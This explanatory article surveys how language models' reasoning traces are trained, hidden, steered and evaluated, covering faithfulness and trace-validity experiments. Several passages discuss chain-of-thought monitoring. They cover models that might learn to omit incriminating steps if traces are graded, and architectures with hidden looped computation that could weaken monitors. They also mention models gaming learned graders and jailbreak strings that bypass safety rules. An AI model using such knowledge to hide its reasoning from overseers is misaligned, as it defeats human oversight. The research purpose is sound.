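# Controlling and judging the intermediate reasoning of language models

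## What intermediate reasoning is, and what it means to control or judge it

Intermediate reasoning is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. On a maths problem, it can include sums, false starts, the word "wait" and a second attempt. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or intermediate tokens. They disagree about the name because some deny that the text is reasoning, though the word "trace" by itself is neutral on that question.

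People want to control traces by keeping them short and cheap, restricting them to one language, hiding them from customers, or doing without them. They also want to judge traces, because a trace that showed how a model reached its answer would let a reader catch mistakes and misconduct that are not visible in the answer alone. The two aims interact, because when a model can follow instructions about how to write its trace, a tidy trace may reflect those instructions rather than how the model reached its answer. But it is questionable whether standards of good reasoning apply at all to a trace the model cannot control.

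### How a model writes, and where the trace sits

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and passes it once through its layers (a forward pass), which yields a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a question x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

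P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) splits such an output into a trace z and an answer y. The model generates z first and computes y from an input that includes every token of z, so the trace can change the answer. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will, since y may hardly vary with z.

A trace also adds computation. Each forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore struggles with any search whose length depends on the problem, where each step builds on the last and the search must stop once it finds its target. The model can get around this limit by writing a partial result into the text, where the next pass can pick it up. They cite an idealised result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer (the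 standard design for language models) can simulate any computation of t steps if it may write t tokens. Using a bigger model also adds computation per token, as does running a model's layers several times before each token. Reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written trace, though, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out.

Special markers separate the trace from the answer. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the trace as the tokens between the markers that open and close the model's thinking, and everything afterwards as the main response. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, a family of models anyone can download, puts the trace in an "analysis" channel and the answer in a "final" one. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) stresses that the trace is ordinary text, and that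 the model has learned to keep its rough work between the markers. But Ronacher has seen older models, with thinking switched off, write their reasoning into a command-line tool instead, as commands whose output is discarded.

### Twelve pens

A small problem makes the distinctions easier to hold on to. Pens cost 3 for £2. What do 12 cost? Suppose a model responds in one of these ways:

- Trace A: "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Four groups at £2 make £8." Answer: £8.
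- Trace B: "12 minus 4 is 8, so £8." Answer: £8.
- Response C: no trace. Answer: £8.

All of these answers are right, but only A shows a good inference. The subtraction in B is correct, but B doesn't explain what the 4 stands for, or why taking it from a number of pens should leave a number of pounds. A generous reader can fill in the missing argument. At £1 each, twelve pens would cost £12, and the offer takes £1 off each of the four groups. That argument is sound and works for any number of groups, but the reader has supplied it.

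Response C gives a reader only the £8 to assess. That answer isn't necessarily a guess, since a model can easily compute a sum this small in a single pass. Developers can also produce such responses on purpose. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a training set-up whose prompt requires a direct answer with no reasoning before it.

### How reasoning models learn to write traces

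Many language models write a trace if a user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Some developers first train the model to imitate expert traces. The main step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

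In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe a well-known training method. They gave a base model a template with one pair of markers for its reasoning and another for its answer. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. A rule-based program scored each output on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed the format, weighting the two equally and ignoring the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

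Checking only the final answer takes little effort, but it can misjudge even that answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may solve a problem and still lose the reward because it wrote the answer in an unexpected form, such as "eight pounds" where the checker required a numeral.

The larger gap concerns the trace, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) puts it in symbols. One indicator equals 1 if the trace is logically accurate and complete, and 0 if it is not. Another does the same for the answer. The reward equals the answer's indicator, and the trace's indicator plays no part in it. Training then compares each output with the others in its group:

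advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If we add a fourth response, D, to the pens example, and it answers £6, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A, B and C each get an advantage of about +0.58, and D gets −1.73. DeepSeek's format score would mark C down for its missing trace, but it would still treat A and B alike. Even when the reward ignores the trace, the update applies to the whole output, including the trace, so training makes the odd subtraction in B more likely by the same rule as the sound working in A.

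Over thousands of problems, training may come to favour A. A model that subtracts 4 from every number will soon get answers wrong, and training will then make that habit less likely. Answer-only rewards can therefore favour correct reasoning without anyone grading it, but they cannot guarantee it. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) likewise describe this training as making correct answers more likely without ensuring that the traces are correct.

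Developers could also grade the steps, using rewards called process rewards. Guo and colleagues decided against using a learned grader for reasoning tasks, because in large training runs the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without doing the task. OpenAI has another reason not to grade the steps, which is that its staff read traces for signs of misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for innocent-looking traces might learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

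The rule has exceptions, some deliberate. In later stages of training, Guo and colleagues rewarded traces for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance, and used a safety score that covered both the trace and the answer. Their helpfulness score covered only the final summary. Other exceptions were accidental. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had graded traces against company policy. OpenAI found no clear drop in how informative the traces were, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake in around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It is therefore fair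 to assume by default that a reasoning model's traces were not graded, but that assumption is not safe for any particular model.

### What users get to see

Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss can read the full trace, but the big commercial services mostly show less. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that the company does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers an optional summary. Another OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for withholding the tokens. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide to thinking in Gemini models, describes a similar arrangement, in which users see only the final output by default and can request a summary. Customers of both companies still pay for the full trace.

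Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the summary most explicitly. No setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and on the newest Claude models developers see it only if they ask for it. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas and that providing them instead of the raw trace prevents misuse.

A trace is harder to judge when users see only a summary of it. A summariser given trace B might well write "worked out the cost from the number of groups", which is a better argument than B contains. A user who checks that sentence is checking the summariser's work. Withholding traces also limits outside research. Kwon and colleagues left closed models out of their tests because, as of October 2025, the companies' interfaces did not supply the traces. The companies can study their own models' traces, and OpenAI does.

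### Asking, steering and training

The simplest way to control a trace is to instruct the model, for example to reason only in French, in fewer than 80 words or without commas. Kwon and colleagues built a test from such instructions, which a program can check. In the six open-weight models they tried, at most a quarter of traces complied. An instruction can change the wording of a trace without making the reasoning better or worse. In the pens example, an instruction to reason without digits would turn A into "four groups at two pounds make eight pounds" and leave the inference unchanged.

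Outside steering acts directly on the text, the length limit or the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes the next token), so it does not rely on the model's cooperation. Ronacher describes a simple case in DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models. To turn thinking off, the program itself writes the marker that closes the thinking, and the model continues as if the trace were over. A hard token limit is cruder. OpenAI warns that generation may hit the limit in the middle of the trace, and the customer then pays for the tokens but gets no answer. A researcher could also paste "12 minus 4 is 8" into the start of a trace and see what the model does with it.

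Training controls reasoning by changing the model itself, so the effect carries over to later requests. For example, DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, and Kwon and colleagues improved one model's compliance by fine-tuning it on synthetic traces that followed instructions.

These methods overlap. For example, many services offer an "effort" setting. Ronacher found that in gpt-oss this setting is a line of text in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), not a direct control over how the model runs. It works because training has taught the model to respond to that line, so it combines instruction and training.

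It still matters which kind of control a result concerns, because success with one kind is little evidence of success with the others. Cutting a trace off with a program, for example, doesn't show that the model can shape its own trace. A model that can shape its trace on request might also do so when nobody has asked, which is why developers don't treat better control as purely good news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's greater control over its own trace among the findings behind a decline in how well monitors can oversee the model.

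### Right, valid, faithful

An answer is correct if it matches the truth, as £8 does. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to measure validity and faithfulness in their own right rather than infer them from the share of correct answers.

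| | Is the answer right? | Is the trace valid? | Is the trace faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | The text cannot settle it |
| B | Yes | No | The text cannot settle it |
| C | Yes | No trace | No trace |

The last column is the hardest to judge. A model might have met the pens question many times in its training data, recalled £8 from memory and written the working in A because answers to such questions usually come with working. A would then be valid but unfaithful. B could be invalid but faithful, a bad argument that the model did depend on. Or the model may have multiplied four by two somewhere in its layers while it wrote about subtraction. Reading the traces more carefully won't settle which of these happened, so an investigator has to intervene, for example by changing a step in the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

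Validity and correctness are more closely related. If every step is correct and the conclusion follows from the steps, the answer can hardly be wrong. But an invalid trace can still reach a correct answer, as B shows, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence of good traces.

### Where the views part

Suppose a teacher had to mark A and B. Nwadike and colleagues treat a trace as reasoning written down where others can inspect it, so on their view A deserves the better mark even though the answers agree. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces help models get answers right but deny that this makes them meaningful to a reader. They would have the teacher check the answer, £8, and put little trust in how reasonable A looks. Some philosophers would refuse to mark either, because they think a model does not infer anything and so standards of inference do not apply to it.

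The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether answers depend on what traces contain and how well traces hold up against logic and probability. It is also partly about what inference requires, which experiments alone cannot settle. People who hold any of these positions can also disagree on a practical question about control, which is whether a trace should follow the user's instructions like any other output or whether developers should leave it alone so that it stays useful as evidence.

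## The view that a trace is reasoning and should be judged as reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to treat a language model's written trace as part of its performance, as a teacher does when marking trace A above trace B. They define reasoning so that a written trace can count as reasoning. They also argue that, because of how these models compute, much of the computation on long problems has to pass through the trace.

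### Reasoning as search

On their definition, reasoning is a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in an answer, by way of intermediate concepts. They find the idea in John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to bring in others to discover whether they agree. In the formal version, a system starts from an input x and moves through a series of states:

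s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The system chooses each operation fₜ based on the state it has just reached, and it stops at the first state where a test H(x, sₜ) equals 1. Both the sequence of operations and its length therefore depend on the intermediate states.

In an old number puzzle, you start with a whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. The goal is to count the steps. From 6 the states are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is 8. From 27 it takes 111 steps.

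But 27 is a famous case, and a model may have stored the 111. Nwadike and colleagues call this memorisation, which means reproducing training text almost word for word. It tends to fail when the wording changes. One of their examples is naming the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never heard the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work it out.

In their sense, a model that comprehends a question can still answer it when it is reworded, but does not search for the answer. For example, a model asked where Sammy might go to find people can pick "populated areas" because the words belong together. Their example of reasoning is a question about a study in which a special programme helped young children at school. The researchers conclude that a similar programme would help all children. To find the flaw, the model must work out what the argument claims and then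 try each option against it.

The boundaries shift with the training data. A type of maths problem that takes a search when a model has seen three examples may need only a familiar pattern once it has seen 10,000. By that standard, the pens question probably doesn't test any current model's reasoning. It is also hard to tell a question's category by reading it. Nwadike and colleagues list ReClor, a test of logical reading, among the benchmarks that call for search, yet they take one of their examples of comprehension from it. They also assert, without testing it, that a model could not answer the schooling question by association. These problems make their sorting of particular questions doubtful but help their main argument, because if the question and the answer don't reveal how a model got from one to the other, an evaluator has to look at something else.

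### The argument from depth

The claim that the work happens in the trace rests on results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Each pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so a longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, a large enough case will need more steps than any fixed number of layers can perform, unless the model writes down partial results. Writing a trace of t tokens gives the model t passes in sequence.

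*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, makes the first half of this precise. One pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size may grow polynomially with the input and its gates can take majority votes. Engineers designed transformers to do as much as possible in parallel, and this limit is the price. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then work out what different amounts of writing add, for an input of length n:

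| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most a little more: problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | Among other things, any task for a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed set of states and changes state with each symbol it reads |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

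The last two rows rest on the construction for simulating t steps of computation with t tokens. The transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and each token records the machine's new state, what it wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The trace serves as working memory, since the model determines what the tape holds at a given position by looking back for the latest record that concerns it.

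These theorems concern what some suitably built transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to transformers trained by any method. In its main test, an object can sit in any of 60 orientations, and the model has to apply a list of rotations in order and name the final orientation. For long lists, a circuit of fixed depth can do essentially no better than guess. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the trace with irrelevant text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to work without a trace could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

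Larger open-weight models depend on their traces too. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, so a good part of the benchmark needs no written working.

### What the argument assumes

The one-pass limit assumes that the precision of the model's arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. To conclude that one pass cannot do a particular task, such as following every automaton, we also need the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class the task belongs to. The results on what writing adds assume more. They use an idealised form of attention, which is how a model draws on earlier tokens. Each attention head gives equal weight to the tokens it picks out and ignores the rest. The results also bar a token from attending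 to itself and slightly generalise the step that normalises the model's activations. They show only that suitable model weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them.

The limit also concerns what happens as problems grow. Any actual problem has a fixed size, and a deep enough model may get through it in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the longest run of operations that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one readable token and the next. The bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. They count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, so they are far larger than the number of reasoning steps that could fit in one pass.

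The figures depend on the model's design. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different count and finds that no open-weight model that writes a trace has a depth above 17,000. That figure has grown slowly over the years. If a model passed hidden states forward instead of words, its depth would be the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of hidden steps, and the argument that it needs a trace would largely disappear.

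This became a practical worry in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* that part of Astra's network runs in a loop, feeding a block's output back into the same block before the model writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this leaves room for a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models. Raschka is less worried because making a model bigger also moves work out of the trace.

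A few loops per token would raise the bound without removing it, but *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) describes a design that would remove it. Some looped models save memory by letting the early loops of one token read what the late loops of previous tokens stored. Hidden computation can then grow with the length of the text, even if the words are padding. Baert also had OpenAI's models do long strings of arithmetic without a trace, and Astra got about three times as far as the others, even after Baert changed the tasks to block shortcuts. The depth argument doesn't apply to Astra if it shares memory in this way, but the test can't establish whether it does, and nobody outside OpenAI knows.

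### What the words need not mean

If the bound holds, a model that solves a long enough problem must put something in its trace that later passes use. But the words need not have the meanings a reader would give them, and He and colleagues state that their theorems don't require the trace to be faithful or readable. In the rotation task, a model could record the 60 orientations under the names of 60 vegetables and perform just as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat readability as a separate assumption. One reason they give for it is that models learn to write by predicting human text, so their words should keep roughly their usual meanings. They add that much heavier reinforcement learning could weaken this.

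Extra tokens can help even when they carry no content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to tell whether any three items in a list summed to zero. It was always right with a row of dots before the answer, but its accuracy was low without them. The dots let it do more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence, so this result is compatible with the depth bound. At the time, models needed specially designed training data to learn to use the dots, and commercial models showed no benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds a modest benefit in newer ones. Kimi K2's accuracy on a two-fact addition task rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens were placed between the question and the answer. A rise in accuracy when a model writes a trace is therefore weak evidence that the trace's content caused the improvement.

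### Why mark the working

Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can happen internally. They compare this to Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost his speech but could not have shown it to others without a communication device. Companies often keep their models' weights and activations private, and outsiders would find them hard to interpret anyway, but outsiders can check a trace. The trace doesn't have to be prose. An evaluator can run a program that a model wrote as its working, or replay the model's calls to other software.

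People who hold this view want researchers to match their claims to their evidence. A score based on answers alone supports a claim about task performance, and publishing the traces without testing them adds little. Researchers who claim that a model reasons should check the steps and, where possible, whether the answer depends on them.

The depth argument also applies to the grader. He and colleagues point out that a grader that reads a trace in a single pass can verify it only if each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps. If the trace skips a long stretch of work, the grader would have to redo that work, so a correct trace can still be too terse for a single-pass grader to verify.

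### Imitation as reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this ability can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud by writing a step, testing it, correcting it and continuing from the result. If the imitation solves the problem, Kempt and Lavie are willing to call it reasoning. They note that people also learn much of their reasoning by copying others, and often use rules of thumb without understanding the principles behind them.

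They therefore want to stop using the image of the "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe a model that strings likely words together without understanding them. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can get information from what it has just written and use it.

Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning has no grounding in the world, no common sense and no understanding, and that this makes it brittle. An awkward input can disrupt it, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Responding to Felin and Holweg's argument that models lack the causal theories people use to judge what is possible, they agree that human and machine reasoning differ, but reply that most people, most of the time, don't reason from first principles either. They also consider the stronger claim that the trace puts into words a real manipulation of symbols inside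 the model, and find little reason to believe it yet.

Calling any successful imitation "reasoning" confuses whether the model solved the problem with whether its working was any good. Trace B also imitates working and gets the right answer, so a teacher needs a standard of validity to prefer trace A. Nwadike and colleagues supply one, but Kempt and Lavie mostly don't. Kempt and Lavie describe training in which human raters reward logically coherent solutions, which would give some assurance about the steps, but DeepSeek's main training stage rewarded only the answer and the format. Kempt and Lavie's definition also leaves the sceptic's question open, since a sceptic will deny that the model has any intellectual capacity of its own to exercise.

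### The objection from unfaithfulness

A model may write a sound argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge the evidence for this, including traces that rationalised an answer after the fact and answers that stayed the same when researchers heavily edited the trace. They reply that some tests are too strict because these tests count a trace as unfaithful whenever it omits a cue that influenced the answer. They cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an unmentioned cue can still influence the answer through the trace.

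Proponents of this view reply more broadly that researchers should measure and improve faithfulness, and need not assume it at the outset. If changing an important step reliably changes the answer, that is some evidence that the trace reflects what the model relied on. Several research groups have also trained models so that their answers depend more on their stated steps.

This is a reasonable plan for research, but it is less useful to someone who has a single trace to judge today. A valid trace shows that a good argument for the answer exists, which is useful regardless of who or what wrote it. To conclude that the model used that argument, the reader needs test results for that model on similar problems, and even those are averages that may not hold for that trace. The depth argument helps when the problem is long, because an ordinary transformer cannot have done all the work in one pass.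 It gives no reason to think that the trace contributed to the answer when the question is as short as the one about the pens.

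## The view that a trace helps the model but has no reliable meaning for readers

Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue that people should check a model's answer and put little trust in its trace, even though writing a trace often helps the model. They ask researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking", because they think these names give users false confidence and lead researchers into fruitless projects.

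They ask whether the question and the trace together lead to the answer in a way a reader can follow logically, leaving aside whether models reason as people do. They argue that traces "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning", and that a passage may read like sound reasoning only because the training data contained similar passages. They allow that a trace may sometimes mean what it appears to mean.

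Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of the word "aha", which DeepSeek's model wrote in the middle of a problem and its developers presented as a moment of insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. The group argues that the model has no such internal state to change, because its next forward pass differs from the previous one only by having one more token as input. This argument is slightly hasty, because the pass that produced "aha" also did some computation, which may have registered a mistake in an earlier step. Such questions are hard to settle from ordinary prose, so the group turned to problems where a program can check every step.

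### Mazes with traces a program can check

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. It gives each cell a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the number left. It explores the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. Each time it adds a cell or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and its g and h values.

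*Beyond A\** (2024) had already shown that transformers can learn to write such traces. On more than 90% of test mazes, its models wrote thousands of tokens without getting one wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues added a program that replays a trace and rejects it at the first illegal move, such as exploring a wall. The program also rejects a trace if the model's final path differs from the one the trace leads to.

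One model trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes and another on 500,000 cave-like mazes. Each started from random weights and had about 380 million parameters. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, the loop-free model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The cave model's figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. Correct paths came with valid traces much less often on problems that needed longer searches than any in training. In the hardest group, another model solved 16.2% of the mazes, and only about half of its correct paths had valid traces.

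Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a correct path does not reliably indicate a valid trace. This conclusion is fair for hard or unfamiliar mazes. On familiar mazes, path correctness and trace validity matched closely, even though a single bad line among thousands makes the whole trace invalid.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then trained new models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with another maze's trace. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet the one trained on loop-free mazes solved 83.3% of new ones, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on paths alone solved 10%. On a type of cave-like maze absent from both models' training, a model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for one trained on correct traces.

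Models trained on a mix of the two kinds of trace did worse than models trained on either kind alone. When a quarter, half or three-quarters of the traces in smaller training sets were swapped, models solved 60% to 65% of the mazes. Accuracy recovered when every trace was swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to follow a consistent pattern more than they need to be correct.

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze being solved, so it cannot help by recording progress on it. It may help by letting the model do more computation in parallel, as rows of dots did for the transformers trained by Pfau and colleagues. The model may also have learned how grids work from learning to write legal search steps. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

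The result also looks weaker in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times the size of the others, and describe the outcome as largely consistent with their main findings. But this model solved 99.7% of familiar mazes without a trace, which left almost no room for traces to improve its score. On an unfamiliar type of maze with long corridors, only correct traces helped. The model solved 99.3% of these mazes after training on correct traces, 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone.

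### The same test in school arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the test on word problems. Kambhampati is a co-author. Each problem states several quantities, some of them irrelevant, and asks for another that depends on them. A program knows which quantities each step should use, so it can catch a step that does the right sum with the wrong inputs. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, and the swapped traces did much worse than in the mazes:

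| Test | No trace in training | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, familiar mazes | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, long-corridor mazes | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Small model, sums of up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Small model, sums of exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |

A model that always answered zero would get about 15% of these sums right, so the last figure is close to failure. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout of the grid but not its size, while longer sums need more steps in sequence. This fits the argument from depth, that the content of a trace should matter most when the model can't solve the problem in one pass.

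Traces still didn't have to be valid to be useful. In another version, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of each trace's sentences. The resulting model never wrote a trace that passed the check, but it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. Calling these traces invalid is harsh, though, since the scrambled part kept all its names and numbers and the remaining sentences were intact.

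Even for the model trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 31.6% on problems with 23. More than half of those invalid traces contained no error that a reader could detect without comparing them with the problem. Many of the answers were right by luck. Of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers at 23 operations, 234 used a wrong quantity or result that happened to have the right value, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

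In the counts from Puduppully and colleagues, a valid trace was still strong evidence that the answer was right, provided that someone had properly checked the trace. At 23 operations, the answer was right after 94% of the valid traces and 32% of the invalid ones.

The study also found that a trace can make a model seem to plan more than it does. Models trained on these problems compute only the quantities they need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But the training traces also contained only needed calculations, and models trained on traces padded with unneeded ones wrote padded traces. When Puduppully and colleagues left a problem's text unchanged but asked about a different quantity, the standard model sometimes kept working towards the original one. In problems with many irrelevant quantities, the share of correct answers with padded traces rose from about 1% to nearly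 10%. Most traces still had no padding, so copying probably doesn't fully explain why models skip unneeded calculations.

### Wrong traces in question answering

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models of one to two billion parameters to answer questions in ordinary language. Before answering, the models wrote a two-step trace that named the type of question and then quoted the fact that answers it. A second training set had the wrong type and the wrong fact in every trace but kept the right answer. One question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University. A model trained on the wrong traces quoted his job at a British air force college and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

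Kambhampati and colleagues report that training on incorrect traces even outperformed training on correct ones, but this was clearly true on only one of the three datasets, which has questions about overlapping events like the one above. One model scored 63.9% there after training on incorrect traces, 52.9% after correct ones and 60.3% with no trace. On real search queries, both models did best with correct traces, and on simple stories, both did best with no trace. When Bhambri and colleagues tried a model with eight billion parameters on the questions about overlapping events, it scored 82.0% after training on correct traces, 79.3% after incorrect ones and 82.9% with no trace.

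This training also rewards a model for ignoring its trace, because the trace always points to the wrong fact and the answer is always right. Bhambri and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learns the structure of the traces and disregards their meaning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to answer independently of what it has written, but not that a model trained in the usual way has learned to do so.

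They also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the hardest to follow, scoring about 3.4 out of 5 for comprehensibility, while traces built by rule scored above 4.5. However, training on the DeepSeek traces gave the highest accuracy in most of the models they tested. The traces that best help a model learn can therefore differ from those people find clearest, although a trace that is hard to follow can still have a reliable meaning.

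### What further reinforcement learning does

Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used, rewarding only the answer. This did not reliably repair invalid traces. The cave model's accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Outputs with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% of its total. The loop-free model became more accurate, and its trace validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Its swapped-trace counterpart reached 99.5% accuracy without ever writing a valid trace.

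*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* gives a reason to expect improvement. Let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the chance that a correct trace leads to the right answer, and β the chance that an incorrect one does. In a large group of attempts whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage of a correct trace is

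(1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training should make correct traces more common. The researchers compared a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model with a version trained with rewards based only on its answers. They gave both versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and used another model to judge the traces. For every number of attempts, the trained version was more likely to produce at least one attempt with both a correct trace and a correct answer.

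The cave model shows that this improvement isn't guaranteed. The formula simplifies the training and compares correct traces with the average incorrect one, but some kinds of incorrect trace may reach right answers often enough for training to favour them too. The evidence for improvement comes from a much larger model trained on human text, but it depends on a judge that, unlike the maze program, could miss errors in a plausible trace.

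### The trace as an addition to the prompt

If traces don't help by being sound arguments, they must help in some other way. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as something the model has learned to add to its own prompt. For a task T and an addition PA, they write:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here LLM(x) is the model's output for input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The formula means that a correct solution is more likely with the addition than without it. Training then teaches the model to produce a useful addition for each task. For the pens question, the addition could be "twelve pens make four groups of three" or a string of nonsense that has the same effect.

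Researchers have found meaningless strings that can get models to ignore their safety rules when added to a prompt. Other models pass themselves lists of numbers instead of words and still benefit from them. Kambhampati and colleagues call their account speculative. It is also very broad, because the formula covers any addition that helps, whatever the reason, and a sound argument could be one such addition. Nwadike and colleagues could therefore accept the account without changing their view.

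In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe more specifically what the tokens might do. They imagine a person solving a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word between wipes. The person would leave notes, but these might omit some of the working or use a private code, like the vegetable names that could stand for orientations in the rotation task.

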